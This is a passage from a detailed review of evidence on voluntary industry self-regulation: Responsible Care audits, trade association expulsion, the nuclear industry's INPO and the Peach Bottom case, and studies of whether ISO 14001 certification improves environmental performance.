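Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, applied this comparison to the emissions of 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically detectable effect on average. The result held when they used instrumental variables to account for firms' reasons for joining, and under several other sets of assumptions.

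A preliminary 2013 draft of the study, with a larger sample of 4,169 plants, seemed more favorable to the audits only when changes in emissions were measured in pounds. Vidovic and colleagues estimated that certification reduced emissions by about 49,000 pounds a year at each member's plant, but the effect almost disappeared when they measured proportional changes. The average member's plant released more than twice as much as the average outsider's, so the same percentage reduction removed more pounds at members' plants. The proportional estimate is the better guide to whether audits made members try harder.

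Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used the same approach to study accidents at 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 and also found no statistically significant effect. Their 2014 working paper, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, had reached the same conclusion with a larger sample. It counted 150 serious accidents in 16 years. Members together averaged 3.2 accidents a year before 2005 and 3.8 a year from 2005 to 2010, while the average for non-members barely changed, from 5.9 to 6.0.

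In an appendix, Li and colleagues also estimated the effect on the number of people injured or hospitalized, since audits might make accidents less severe without making them less frequent. Most estimates pointed toward fewer injuries and hospitalizations at members' plants after 2005, but none was statistically significant.

The team also tested whether the benefit that Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had reported continued in later years. Using a similar model, the team found no significant effect of membership on accidents from 1995 to 2010. They suggested that the program had helped only in its early years, or that other chemical firms had since caught up. In the appendix, which split the period at 2005, membership was associated with more accidents in the earlier years and fewer in the later ones, with the later estimate significant at the 10% level. This could mean that the audits worked,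 but the model relied partly on the same doubtful instrument. The before-and-after comparison, which is better suited to the question, showed no such improvement.

To explain the different results on safety and pollution, the working paper argued that outside audits would help where a program had been failing, as with emissions, but would add little where it was already succeeding, as with accidents. The first part of this argument relied on the favorable result in the 2013 draft on emissions. The published study found no detectable effect on emissions either, so the explanation lost its main support.

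### Whether the studies could have detected a modest gain

A finding of no significant effect is informative only if the study could have detected an effect of a realistic size. In the 2014 working paper, the estimated effect of certification was an increase of 0.09 accidents per 100 plants a year, with a 95% interval from 0.44 fewer to 0.62 more. Members' plants averaged 0.81 accidents per 100 plants a year over the whole period. The results are therefore consistent with the audits having prevented about a third of members' accidents.

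The estimate makes a very large benefit unlikely. But the analysis would have had an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant effect only if the audits prevented roughly 0.76 accidents per 100 plants a year, which is nearly all the accidents. The published version used about half as many observations, so it was probably no better at detecting a modest improvement.

The evidence on emissions is more precise but does not rule out a moderate effect. In the 2013 draft, the 95% interval for the change in emissions ran from about a 14% decrease to a 14% increase. A 10% cut would be worthwhile, and the study could easily have missed it.

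The economists' definition of certification may also have hidden some of its effect. They treated it as starting in 2005 for every member, although some companies did not complete an audit until 2007 and not every plant received one. Members had known since 2002 that auditors were coming, so they may have made improvements before 2005, which the comparison would count as performance before certification.

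Audits can also improve a program by driving out its worst members. The accident studies could not measure this well because the association refused to supply membership records for 2002 to 2004, despite repeated calls and emails. The economists assumed that firms listed in both 2001 and 2005 had remained members throughout. If a firm had left by 2005, they dropped its plants from the data after 2001, so any firm that left to avoid an audit would have disappeared from the comparison.

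### What the auditors checked, and for whom

The audits may also have had little effect because they focused on management systems. The American Chemistry Council's *Understanding a Management System Approach* describes the goal of an audit as determining how effective a company's system is. Companies had to show progress toward better performance, but the standard set no limit on emissions or accidents. An auditor could confirm that a plant had identified its hazards, assigned someone to deal with them and reviewed the results, all without judging whether the plant had become safe enough.

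A company could therefore pass an audit by documenting and organizing what it already did. The audits would still have made symbolic adoption harder than it was under the old self-assessments, because a company had to show an outsider a working system. But they would not have forced the company to buy the equipment that large emissions cuts usually require.

Auditors also had a commercial reason to avoid being too strict, because each company was its auditor's client and could switch to another. ABS Group, the first firm accredited to certify companies under RC14001, advertises a method that meets all the requirements while allowing "flexibility to meet the needs of our clients". ANAB's *RCMS® Approval Program and Audit Service Providers* states that ANAB, an accreditation body, is the only organization that approves auditors for the program's own management system. It does so under an agreement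 with the American Chemistry Council and uses the council's requirements and procedures. Auditors therefore followed rules written by an association of their clients, even though they were independent of the company they inspected.

The evaluations do not prove that auditors were lenient, because they did not compare strict auditors with lax ones, or auditors paid by companies with auditors paid by someone else. Li, Khanna and Vidovic's working paper suggests another reason for the lack of an effect on accidents: basic safety measures were cheap and in every firm's interest, so members and non-members would both have taken them without an audit.

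The association is much more positive about the results. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004 and a 26% fall in members' rate of recordable employee injuries and illnesses since 2017. 3E, a chemical safety information company, reported in December 2024 that members were three times safer than chemical companies outside the association. The association's chief executive told 3E that members had to show what they did, not just say they were doing it.

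These figures don't separate the effect of the audits or the program from wider trends and earlier differences between firms. The claim that members are three times safer is also hard to compare with the economists' data, in which members had slightly more serious accidents per plant. Official injury rates are usually based on hours worked, so a large plant can have a low injury rate and still be more likely than a small one to have a serious accident in a given year.

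### Fewer planned inspections

Members did gain some relief from government inspectors. OSHA inspects plants for reasons such as accidents, complaints and referrals from other agencies, but it also plans some inspections in advance. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, focused on the planned inspections because a plant's current performance does not trigger them. They found strong evidence that members received fewer of these than non-members, and some evidence that the inspections were more lenient.

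Membership did not make an inspection less likely overall, because OSHA continued to respond to accidents and complaints. But planned inspections tend to be more stringent than other visits, so Li and Khanna concluded that members still received significantly less regulatory attention.

A firm that expected frequent inspections might join Responsible Care in the hope of reducing them, which would make membership appear to reduce inspections less than it did. In a 2016 version of the study, Li and Khanna addressed this with a control function. They first predicted which firms would take part, then added to their model of inspections the part of each firm's decision that the prediction could not explain. Like the instrumental variables method, this is only as reliable as the instrument it uses.

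Fewer inspections could be a sensible reward for good performance. OSHA cannot visit every plant, and it has used past injury rates to decide where to send inspectors. If members were safer, inspectors could do more good elsewhere. But a regulator might treat membership as evidence of safety when the program has not made its members safer. In the pollution study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggested that something similar might explain members' poor results, although Li and Khanna's evidence concerns OSHA, not the agency that regulates emissions.

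Losing an inspection could substantially raise a plant's accident risk. The 2014 working paper on accidents found that each additional OSHA inspection of a plant two to five years earlier was associated with 0.63 fewer serious accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with an average rate of 0.69 in the sample. This probably overstates the benefit, because OSHA often inspects a plant after an accident, and a plant that has just had a rare accident is unlikely to have another soon. Still, if inspections prevent even a fraction of that number, lighter inspection could cancel a modest gain from the program or its audits.

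### Less damage from other firms' accidents

Accidents at other chemical firms also stopped hurting members' share prices, but non-members benefited just as much. Barnett and King found that the benefit depended on where the accident happened.

Before the program, an accident at a firm in the association reduced the value of other chemical firms by about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a firm outside it. This extra loss disappeared after the program began. After accounting for that change, Barnett and King found no significant evidence that the program had protected the industry in any other way. Investors seem to have stopped treating an accident at a member's plant as a warning about the whole industry.

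Barnett and King attribute this to members having become better at providing information. Members held thousands of plant tours and worked with local officials, so a later accident was less of a surprise. The association also coordinated its members' emergency response and improved a center that told firefighters and other responders how to handle particular chemicals. After touring an Exxon plant, one city manager said he no longer had the fears he once had, although he still expected accidents.

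Barnett and King controlled for the number of people injured and whether an employee had died, so less severe accidents do not easily explain investors' calmer reaction. Better information may have corrected exaggerated fears, or it may have reassured investors more than the program's safety record justified. We cannot tell which from share prices. Compulsory audits cannot explain the calmer reaction, because the data end in 2000, when members were still assessing themselves.

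## Programs that could punish members: forestry and nuclear power

Responsible Care expelled nobody, so its record can't show what a program with real penalties would achieve. Some programs in other industries did punish members. A comparison of four trade association programs found that at least one attracted dirtier firms and another attracted cleaner ones. It also found that the programs that avoided attracting dirty firms had a history of expelling members. The nuclear power industry's program was backed by a stronger threat, because a federal regulator could close a plant. In the best-documented case, the industry's own inspectors criticized a plant for more than two years with little lasting effect until the regulator shut it down.

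### What expulsion can achieve

A voluntary program has limited power over its members because any of them can leave. Lenox contrasts such programs with communities that could punish people more directly, such as some New England harbors where lobstermen cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfished. Companies can't destroy a competitor's property, and the harshest penalty most trade associations can impose is expulsion.

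Suppose a program's label is worth $5 million a year to any firm, and following the code costs a clean firm $2 million and a dirty firm $8 million. If nobody checks, both firms do best by joining and ignoring the code, because each then keeps the full $5 million. If the program reliably expels firms that ignore the code, the clean firm complies and gains $3 million. The dirty firm stays out, because complying would cost it more than the label is worth.

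In this example, the threat of expulsion prevents both adverse selection and moral hazard, but the dirty firm pollutes as much as before. Only a penalty that also applies to firms outside the program could change that, and it would have to exceed the net $3 million a year that the dirty firm would lose by complying. A program that expels members can therefore have cleaner members than its rivals without reducing the worst firms' pollution.

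### Four trade associations compared

*Industry self-regulation and adverse selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared programs run by associations of chemical manufacturers, chemical distributors, textile makers and forest products companies. According to Lenox's summary, the sample contained more than 4,000 US firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. The table combines that summary with Nash's account of the four programs' rules around 2000.

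| Program | Outside checks | Strongest penalty | Expulsions | Firms attracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (chemicals) | Optional | Disclosure to other members | None, according to the association | Dirtier |
| Responsible Distribution Process (chemical distribution) | Compulsory | Expulsion | 12 | No separate result in the summary |
| Encouraging Environmental Excellence (textiles) | None | Peer pressure | None reported | No separate result in the summary |
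| Sustainable Forestry Initiative (forest products) | Optional | Expulsion | Probably some | Probably cleaner |

The textile program required the least of its members. Members could join the association without adopting the code, and only about a third adopted it. The association wanted to distinguish American textiles from cheaper imports, and participants tended to supply brands such as Levi's and The Gap, which had their own codes. The requirement on supplier and customer relations was only that participants describe how they had worked with both groups on environmental concerns.

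The distributors enforced their code most visibly. In 1992, the association suspended several companies that had missed the deadline for their first self-assessment, and all of them later complied and rejoined. It later expelled 12 companies, all for refusing outside checks, and Nash reports none expelled for causing pollution. By April 2000, auditors had completed more than 120 site visits and found three companies that needed a second audit and had a year to correct their problems.

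The Sustainable Forestry Initiative began in 1994, when the industry had a poor reputation. In polls commissioned by the largest companies, about 55% of respondents believed the industry did not practice sustainable forestry. The government had also listed the northern spotted owl as a threatened species, which ended logging on about 9 million acres of the Pacific Northwest. The American Forest & Paper Association made the program a condition of membership, and participants pledged to promote diverse habitats and look after their land. A critic complained in BuildingGreen's *AF&PA Not Doing Enough* that members would face no external review of any kind. The association later introduced outside certification but left it optional.

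Lenox's summary does not name the two programs with contrasting results. The one that attracted dirtier firms matches Responsible Care, for which he reports the same finding elsewhere. The one that attracted cleaner firms was probably the Sustainable Forestry Initiative. Lenox links the better result to a history of expulsions, and of the two programs that could expel members, only the forestry program belonged to a manufacturing industry in the sample. The summary gives the direction of both results but not their size.

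Lenox presents expulsion as a speculative explanation, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. A sample of 4,000 firms can show fairly precisely who joined each program, but it includes only four sets of rules to compare. The programs also differed in their customers, their critics and the kind of harm they addressed. The forestry program, for instance, competed with the Forest Stewardship Council, whose certification scheme gave outsiders another standard to judge it by.

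Having mostly clean members might also be what makes an association able to punish, since it can expel a few laggards without losing the firms it depends on for dues. And since the forestry association imposed its code on all its members, some of the apparent selection may reflect who already belonged when the program began, as it did with Responsible Care.

Another difficulty is that the Sustainable Forestry Initiative is mainly about how companies manage land. A firm with a clean paper mill may still log carelessly, so a finding about pollution is weak evidence of whether the firm kept its forestry promises. The comparison also covers only which firms joined, not whether members improved afterwards. It suggests that a program can avoid becoming a refuge for polluters, and that expulsion may help, but it can't show that the threat of expulsion reduced any harm.

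Nash hypothesizes that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners. A group of 18 chemical manufacturers paid for closer inspections of distributors that handled particularly hazardous chemicals. An ordinary audit might confirm that a distributor had a written procedure for unloading trucks, but in these inspections, the inspectors recorded how workers actually unloaded them. A distributor that did badly could lose a major supplier, which would usually hurt it far more than losing a label. Nash suggests that others test the hypothesis by comparing distributors of Responsible Care members' products with distributors of other manufacturers' products.

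### The nuclear industry's institute

Andrew King argues more broadly in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programs get their coercive power from outside groups or from the threat of regulation. The leading example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities set up after the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (Claims Journal, 2010) reports that a panel appointed by President Jimmy Carter had recommended it.

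The Three Mile Island accident gave every operator a reason to care about its competitors' mistakes. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered INPO as a possible model for oil companies, found that the reaction to the accident had kept the nuclear industry from expanding in the United States for more than three decades. It reasoned that neither the public nor the government would let such an industry operate if it had many accidents.

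INPO had far fewer companies to watch than the chemical association did. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*, it inspected 104 reactors at 66 sites, run by 26 utilities, every 24 months. It scored each plant on a scale where 5 was the worst, reported its findings to the utility's chief executive, and returned early if a plant did badly. Its teams could include people from other utilities, who knew from experience how a well-run plant should look.

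The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could not close a plant, but the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), could. Insurance also put pressure on utilities. By 1984, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insured nuclear plants, required at least one utility, Philadelphia Electric, to have INPO's evaluation reports sent to the insurer as a condition of coverage. Philadelphia Electric ran the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

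### Peach Bottom

In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent Philadelphia Electric's board a confidential letter detailing the institute's history with the plant. Austin (1988), writing for the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC and accepted that management had failed to correct the problems it described.

INPO's inspectors found clear evidence of declining performance in December 1984 and told the company's two most senior executives. They returned a year later, sooner than normal, and rated the plant 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", then wrote again because the executives had been so defensive. After operators mishandled the plant's control rods in March 1986, Pate met the executives privately. The company drew up improvement programs, and after an inspection in October 1986 INPO improved the rating from 5 to 4.

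The NRC had also been losing patience with Peach Bottom. It published a critical assessment of the plant in June 1986 and also imposed a $200,000 penalty for violations caused by operators' errors. On March 31, 1987, it ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on shift. The information came from General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make its operators more professional. They had first raised the matter with the company's managers, without success.

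In its own investigation, the company collected allegations that everyone in the control room had been asleep on one occasion, and that operators had played video games and held rubber band fights there. When INPO asked to see the interviews, the company refused. Pate insisted that a safety organization had an inherent right to the facts, and the company's chief operating officer eventually agreed to let an INPO manager read the interviews.

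INPO now had much more influence because the plant was closed. The NRC (1988) explained that when it shuts a plant for safety reasons, it decides which corrections the operator must make before restarting. In August 1987, Pate warned the company's directors that their recovery plan might satisfy the NRC without fixing the underlying problems, which he traced to corporate management. In September, INPO inspected the plant again and returned its rating to 5.

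Pate's letter of January 1988 went further, criticizing the company for punishing operators and the plant manager while apparently holding no one at headquarters accountable. Pate also asked the chief executive to make the letter available to the NRC's chairman and two other senior officials, and to send it to the insurer and the plant's co-owners. This would put INPO's private criticism before the people who could keep the plant closed. The NRC later noted that the company's restart plan addressed the findings of INPO's report and of the NRC's own inspectors.

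By the end of January, the company had hired 29 people from outside for its nuclear organization and was searching for an outsider to run it. Some of these changes began before Pate's letter, so the letter can't have caused all of them. The NRC had also independently reached a similar view of the company's management. At a public meeting in September 1987, it rejected the company's claim that the problems lay mainly at the plant. The NRC might have forced much the same changes without INPO, although INPO supplied a detailed diagnosis from people who knew how other plants worked.

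Pate argued that the quality inspectors, advisers and review committees added by the recovery plan were excessive in combination and would weaken the authority of the managers responsible for running the plant. Operators had resented the General Electric engineers as outsiders, for example, and Pate thought this resentment had probably made the operators' behavior worse. But the engineers were also the people who exposed that behavior.

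### Whether the regulator made the difference

Peach Bottom supports the argument that a private program works better with a regulator behind it. From 1984 to early 1987, INPO inspected the plant, rated it and appealed to the company's executives, but the problems continued. The NRC's warnings and fine did not solve them either. The company began replacing its nuclear managers on a large scale only after the plant had closed. In terms of the earlier example, the penalty then exceeded the cost of complying, and the company could not avoid it by leaving INPO.

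People who wanted to copy INPO generally accepted this. William Reilly, co-chairman of the oil spill commission, told reporters that any similar body for the oil industry would supplement strong federal regulation.

*Who the Hell is Regulating Who* (1996), by POGO, a group that campaigns against government misconduct, accuses the NRC of giving way to the industry. It says that since 1984 the NRC had closed more than half of 62 high-priority safety issues without requiring plants to do anything. That figure alone doesn't prove the accusation, because some issues may have turned out to need no new rule. But POGO also quotes an NRC commissioner who in 1985 accused the commission's majority of open hostility to the agency's mission. If operators shared that view of the NRC, they may have taken the threat of closure less seriously than the theory assumes.

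It is much harder to establish whether INPO made nuclear power safer overall. INPO inspected all the country's commercial reactors, so there were no non-members to compare with members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that this is common in concentrated industries, where almost all firms adopt a program at once. Comparing safety before and after 1979 would not isolate INPO's effect, because the NRC also introduced many new requirements after Three Mile Island and operators were gaining experience.

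Nuclear power also had the advantage of being a smaller industry than chemicals. With only 26 utilities, executives could know one another and a laggard could not go unnoticed. Similarly few companies develop frontier AI. But small membership doesn't fully explain enforcement, since the chemical distributors expelled members even though their industry was less concentrated.

Reactors were also easier to monitor than hundreds of chemical firms, because inspectors could visit every site. But INPO raised Peach Bottom's rating less than five months before the shutdown. During those months, according to the company's investigation, almost every control room operator was allegedly inattentive or asleep at some point. Even regular expert inspections can miss behavior that stops when inspectors arrive.

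Most utilities in the 1980s had local monopolies, so they could share what they learned from an accident without helping a competitor. The oil spill commission's account of aviation suggests that weak competition may be useful but not essential. Aircraft makers competed for the same customers, yet major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights rose at least tenfold. Better technology and federal regulation also contributed, so aviation, like nuclear power, does not isolate the effect of a private program.

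Of these advantages, only the regulator's role can be partly separated from the rest. Peach Bottom had the same owner, inspectors and local monopoly before and after March 1987, and the main change was that the NRC had closed it. But this is only one plant, and its public record is detailed because it failed so badly. Other plants may have improved after a private warning from INPO, backed by the threat of closure, without leaving such a record.

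## ISO 14001: whether certified plants perform better

The harshest penalty under ISO 14001 itself is the loss of a plant's certificate. The program does not rely on expulsion by competitors or a regulator's threat of closure. In most industries, some plants are certified and many are not, so researchers can compare participants with non-participants, which was impossible for nuclear reactors.

In the main American studies, certified plants did slightly better than similar uncertified plants, but researchers disagree about whether certification caused the difference. In Mexico, regulators fined certified plants as often as comparable uncertified ones. These averages include both plants whose managers use their environmental management systems every day and plants whose managers maintain them mainly for the auditor.

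### What a certificate requires

A plant must set a policy and targets, document its results, audit itself periodically and correct what has gone wrong, according to *Does Eco-Certification Boost Regulatory Compliance in Developing Countries?* (Blackman 2011).

The managers of a furniture factory whose varnish gives off solvent vapor might, for example, write a policy that commits the factory to polluting less and obeying the law. They list the vapor among the factory's significant environmental effects, set a target of using 5% less solvent within a year, and put the head of the finishing shop in charge. Staff weigh the solvent drums every month. An internal audit finds that workers leave the lids off, so the managers buy self-closing lids and check three months later that workers use them. At the end of the year, senior managers review the results and choose the next target.

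An outside auditor would look for evidence of each step but could not fail the factory for setting a target of only 5%. A competitor that emits three times as much vapor could set a target of 1% and earn the same certificate.

ISO 14001 certification is weak evidence even that a plant obeys environmental law. Blackman calls compliance with local environmental law a "supposed requirement" because auditors' strictness varies between and within countries. The political scientists Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, point out that a plant must commit to obeying the law but need not show that its compliance has improved.

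The auditors work for accredited certification bodies and must have no affiliation with the organization they inspect, but that organization chooses and pays the certification body, as under Responsible Care. A certificate usually covers one site and lasts three years, with yearly audits in between. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international rules for certification bodies, the body suspends a certificate if the plant's system persistently or seriously fails to meet ISO 14001, or if the plant refuses an audit. It withdraws the certificate if the plant does not fix the problem. High emissions alone are not grounds for withdrawal. Potoski and Prakash titled their other paper on ISO 14001 *Covenants with weak swords* (2005) because they considered these penalties weak.

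Certification is expensive, even though the program has little power to punish. Around 2000, setting up a management system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant, and an EPA official told Potoski and Prakash that large facilities spent about $1 million on average. The managers they interviewed valued the certificate's reputation, and one plant flew an ISO 14001 flag, though one manager doubted that consumers recognized the certificate.

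### Three American studies

Three papers published in 2005 compared certified and uncertified plants in the United States. Potoski and Prakash studied compliance with clean-air law in one and emissions in another. King, Lenox and Terlaak, in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, studied toxic waste and why plants sought certification. The 95% ranges in the table come from the published standard errors.

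| Study | Plants | Outcome | Correction for selection | Result for certified plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potoski and Prakash, on compliance | 3,709, of which 151 were certified | Share of months out of compliance with clean-air rules, 2000–2001 | Two-equation model with past emissions as the instrument | 7.7 percentage points lower (range 1.0 to 14.3) |
| Potoski and Prakash, on emissions | More than 3,000 | Change in emissions | Controls for past emissions and compliance, plus an adjustment for plants' decisions to join | Larger reductions than at uncertified plants |
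| King and colleagues | 7,899, of which about 7% eventually certified | Toxic waste relative to plant size and industry, 1994–2001 | A constant for each plant, plus its current performance | 0.06 better on a standardized score (range 0.00 to 0.12) |

Potoski and Prakash estimate that certified plants spent about 25 fewer days a year out of compliance. That is a large difference, because the average plant in their sample was out of compliance 11.4% of the time, or about 42 days a year.

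Most of this benefit seems to come from the model's adjustments. The paper gives averages of 11.4% for certified plants and 12.5% for the rest, a gap of only four days a year. One of these figures must be wrong, because the paper also gives 11.4% as the average for the whole sample, which is impossible if the uncertified 96% of plants averaged 12.5%. If the gap is roughly right, the model's estimate of the benefit is much larger because plants with unrecorded reasons to certify also tended, according to the model, to break the rules more. On that estimate, certified plants would have done considerably worse than the others without the standard.

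That inference depends partly on the instrument, a plant's past emissions, which Potoski and Prakash assume affected later compliance only by changing how likely the plant was to certify. In support, they argue that clean-air rules mostly specify equipment and record-keeping, not how much a plant may emit. But a plant with large emissions may also have more equipment that can fail and more permit conditions to break. They report that the result holds without this assumption, although the model then relies on the hidden factors following a bell curve. Simpler regressions also found that certified plants complied better, so the evidence that they did better is stronger than the evidence for how much better.

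Timing is another weakness. The study counted a plant as certified if it had joined by December 2001 but measured compliance throughout 2000 and 2001, so some of the compliance it credits to the standard must have come before certification.

Potoski and Prakash suggest two ways the standard could help. Some plants break rules because nobody there knows what they require, and a management system makes it someone's job to find out. Others break them deliberately, which an outside audit might discourage. The study has no direct evidence for either explanation.

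### Having a system and certifying it

King and colleagues separated a plant's decision to adopt an environmental management system from its decision to certify that system. Most researchers had treated the two as one. A plant can run a system without telling anyone and later pay an auditor to certify it. Many American plants had such systems before ISO 14001 existed.

The researchers identified plants with an environmental management system using the Toxics Release Inventory, in which plants report what changes they have made to reduce waste and where the ideas came from. They recorded a plant as having a system if a change came from an internal audit, a formal suggestion program or a similar source. By this measure, plants had a system in 48% of yearly observations.

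They then estimated how the system and the certificate each affected a plant's environmental performance in the following year. They used the same kind of score as King and Lenox's study of Responsible Care, but reversed it so that a higher score means a cleaner plant:

next year's score = 0.19 × this year's score + 0.08 if the plant has a system + 0.06 if it is certified + a constant for the plant + a constant for the year

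The gain from having a system was statistically significant, but the gain from certification was not. A score of 1 means a plant is cleaner than expected by one standard deviation for its industry, so both gains are small.

The way plants are classified as having a management system probably favors this result. A plant counts as having one only if it reported at least one change that could reduce waste, so plants whose systems produced only paperwork are counted as having none. King and colleagues expect errors in the measure to hide the benefit of systems, because some plants that had one made no recent changes. Both errors are possible, and it isn't clear from the data which has the larger effect.

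If the certificate adds little to performance, plants must have another reason to pay for it. King and colleagues argue that it gives information to customers who cannot see inside the plant. In their data, plants were more likely to certify when their likely buyers were far away or, in most of the models, abroad. Ford, General Motors and Toyota had announced a preference for certified suppliers, and plants that supplied carmakers were much more likely to certify but no more likely to have an environmental management system. Plants under strict state regulation were more likely to have a system but no more likely to certify it. Regulators can inspect a plant's system themselves, whereas a distant carmaker has to rely on the auditor.

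Plants certified to ISO 14001 were dirtier than their peers for their size and industry, scoring 0.18 lower. Some members of the committee behind the standard had told Congress that it would distinguish companies with superior environmental performance.

King and colleagues explain why certification could not be good at both improving plants and identifying those that were already clean. The economist Michael Spence showed that employers can use a diploma to identify productive workers, even if studying taught those workers nothing, as long as less productive workers find it too hard to earn. Customers could use a certificate to identify clean plants in the same way if only clean plants found it worthwhile. But a useful management system also helps dirty plants, which may have the most to gain from it, and customers may press their worst suppliers hardest to adopt one. So the more useful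 the required practices are, the less customers can learn from a certificate about which plants were already clean.

### Why the American results differ

The teams' results differ less than their conclusions do. King and colleagues had tens of thousands of observations, so they called a result significant only if it passed a 1% test, which requires an estimate at least about 2.6 times its standard error. Their estimate for certification was about 2.0 times its standard error, which is borderline under the usual 5% test. Potoski and Prakash's compliance estimate was about 2.3 times its standard error, which passes the 5% test but would fail the 1% test.

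King and colleagues warned against treating their result as proof that certification has no effect, partly because most certificates were only a few years old. Some later accounts leave out this warning. Blackman, for example, summarizes the study as finding that certification had no additional impact on emissions.

The teams also used different comparison groups. Suppose a management system cuts a plant's emissions by 8%, a certificate adds nothing, and half of the uncertified plants have a system, as all certified plants do. Emissions would then fall by 8% at certified plants and by an average of 4% at uncertified ones. A researcher who doesn't know which uncertified plants have systems would attribute the 4-point difference to the certificate. For this reason, King and colleagues regard the favorable result on emissions as consistent with their own. Potoski and Prakash acknowledge that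 they would ideally have controlled for earlier systems, and used past compliance and emissions as a partial substitute.

Compliance is also a different outcome from pollution. A factory might break its permit by filing a report late or skipping an equipment test. Better record-keeping can fix both problems without cutting pollution, so a standard built around procedures should improve compliance more easily than emissions.

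### Fined plants in Mexico

Blackman tested the standard in Mexico, where environmental enforcement was weaker. He combined business registries with records of every fine the federal environmental enforcement agency imposed from 1992 to 2009. His sample contained 80,611 plants and other businesses, 298 of them certified. It excluded state-owned power stations and oil facilities, which held most of the country's certificates.

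About 34% of the certified plants had been fined at some point, compared with 2% of the others. Certified plants were also larger and more often in manufacturing, which the agency targeted, so Blackman controlled for such traits and estimated that a fine in the previous three years roughly doubled a plant's chance of certifying in a given year. Older fines had no clear effect. This suggests that the fines led plants to certify, since a permanent trait such as a complicated production process would not lose its influence after three years. Exporters were 1.9 times as likely to certify as other plants, and importers 2.6 times.

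Blackman then matched each certified plant with uncertified plants that had been about equally likely to certify in the same year, and counted fines from the following year onward. Certified plants received an average of 0.023 fines a year, or about one every 43 years. Depending on the matching method, this was between 0.003 fewer and 0.001 more than their matches received, and no difference was statistically significant. The results were similar when he compared only large manufacturers, and when he matched plants that had been fined only with other plants that had been fined.

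Fines were so rare that the study could have missed a worthwhile improvement. Certified plants received 0.023 fines a year, and Blackman calculates that he could have detected an effect only if the matched plants had received about 0.033. He describes this gap as a 42% reduction, but that is relative to the certified plants' own rate. Relative to the fines they would otherwise have received, the reduction is about 30%.

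The number of fines also depends on how often inspectors visit. If the agency inspected certified plants more closely, perhaps because their records made violations easier to find, the number of fines would understate any improvement. If it rewarded them with fewer visits, as American regulators did with members of some voluntary programs, the number would overstate it. Blackman had no inspection data to check for either bias.

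His preferred explanation is that certification had a limited or temporary effect on compliance. Plants under pressure from regulators did seek certificates, so the program attracted some businesses that were not already clean. But there is no sign that certification prevented further trouble with regulators. Potoski and Prakash had been careful not to claim that ISO 14001 would still work if the law behind it were weaker.

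### Longer and newer evidence

A management system may need more than a few years to affect decisions about expensive equipment. In *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* (2016), Zobel followed 66 certified and 50 uncertified Swedish manufacturers for 12 years. He examined whether a firm's rate of improvement changed after certification, so that firms already improving quickly would not make the standard look effective. He found no statistically significant difference in any of six environmental areas. Certified firms seemed to do somewhat better on energy use and waste, and uncertified firms on air emissions.

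A sample of 116 firms can reveal only large differences. A simple comparison of 66 firms with 50 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The yearly gains in King and colleagues' study were less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so even several years of such gains might not have shown up in Sweden.

The newest large study, *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025), is more favorable. It covers 512 multinational companies outside the service sector from 2013 to 2022 and measures the share of each company's sites that held a certificate, which averaged 51%. The model implies that a company with every site certified would use about 16% less energy per unit of output in the same year than a similar company with none, and would emit about 13% less greenhouse gas per unit of energy. The share of its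 energy from renewable sources would be 5.5 percentage points higher. Certification had no detectable effect on companies' carbon emissions per unit of non-renewable energy.

These estimates come from system GMM (generalized method of moments), a method that accounts for how heavily a company's energy use depends on its use the year before. It uses the company's own earlier data as instruments, assuming that they are not directly connected to whatever unexpectedly changes its energy use today. The study had no outside event, such as a new law in some countries, that pushed some companies to certify and not others, so it presents its findings as associations, not proof of cause.

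The choice of method made a great difference. When the researchers applied ordinary regressions and fixed effects to the same data, they mostly found no benefit. They reply that the simpler models ignore the slow pace of change and treat certification as unaffected by past performance. This is a reasonable objection, but the alternative produces a long-run estimate that is hard to believe. The model divides the immediate effect by the share of energy intensity that does not carry over from one year to the next:

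0.179 ÷ (1 − 0.966) = 5.26

The study reports this as a fall of 5.26% in energy intensity for each additional percentage point of certified sites. Because the model uses logarithms, this implies that a company going from no certified sites to full certification would eventually use 99.5% less energy for the same output, which no management system could achieve. The estimate comes from dividing the immediate effect by a number close to zero, which magnifies any error in that effect. The study is better evidence that certification and efficiency are correlated in large companies than of how much energy certification saves.

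All of these findings concern earlier editions of the standard, so they cannot show whether the 2026 edition's greater emphasis on measurable results will help.

### What reviews of the research conclude

Much of the research rests on managers' opinions. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* cites a 2018 systematic review by Boiral and colleagues, which found that most studies covered one country and used one-time questionnaires. A typical survey asks managers of certified plants whether their plant's environmental performance has improved. Managers who have spent a year preparing for an audit have reason to say yes, and few of the studies addressed that bias.

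Blackman describes a broader review of environmental labels and certificates in five industries where they were common. The review found only two published studies that corrected for differences between producers that chose to join and those that didn't.

Excluding opinion surveys, the 2025 paper lists 16 earlier studies of ISO 14001 that used measured outcomes. Eight found that certified plants or firms improved or performed better, six found no significant difference, and two had mixed results. The paper calls this evidence inconclusive.

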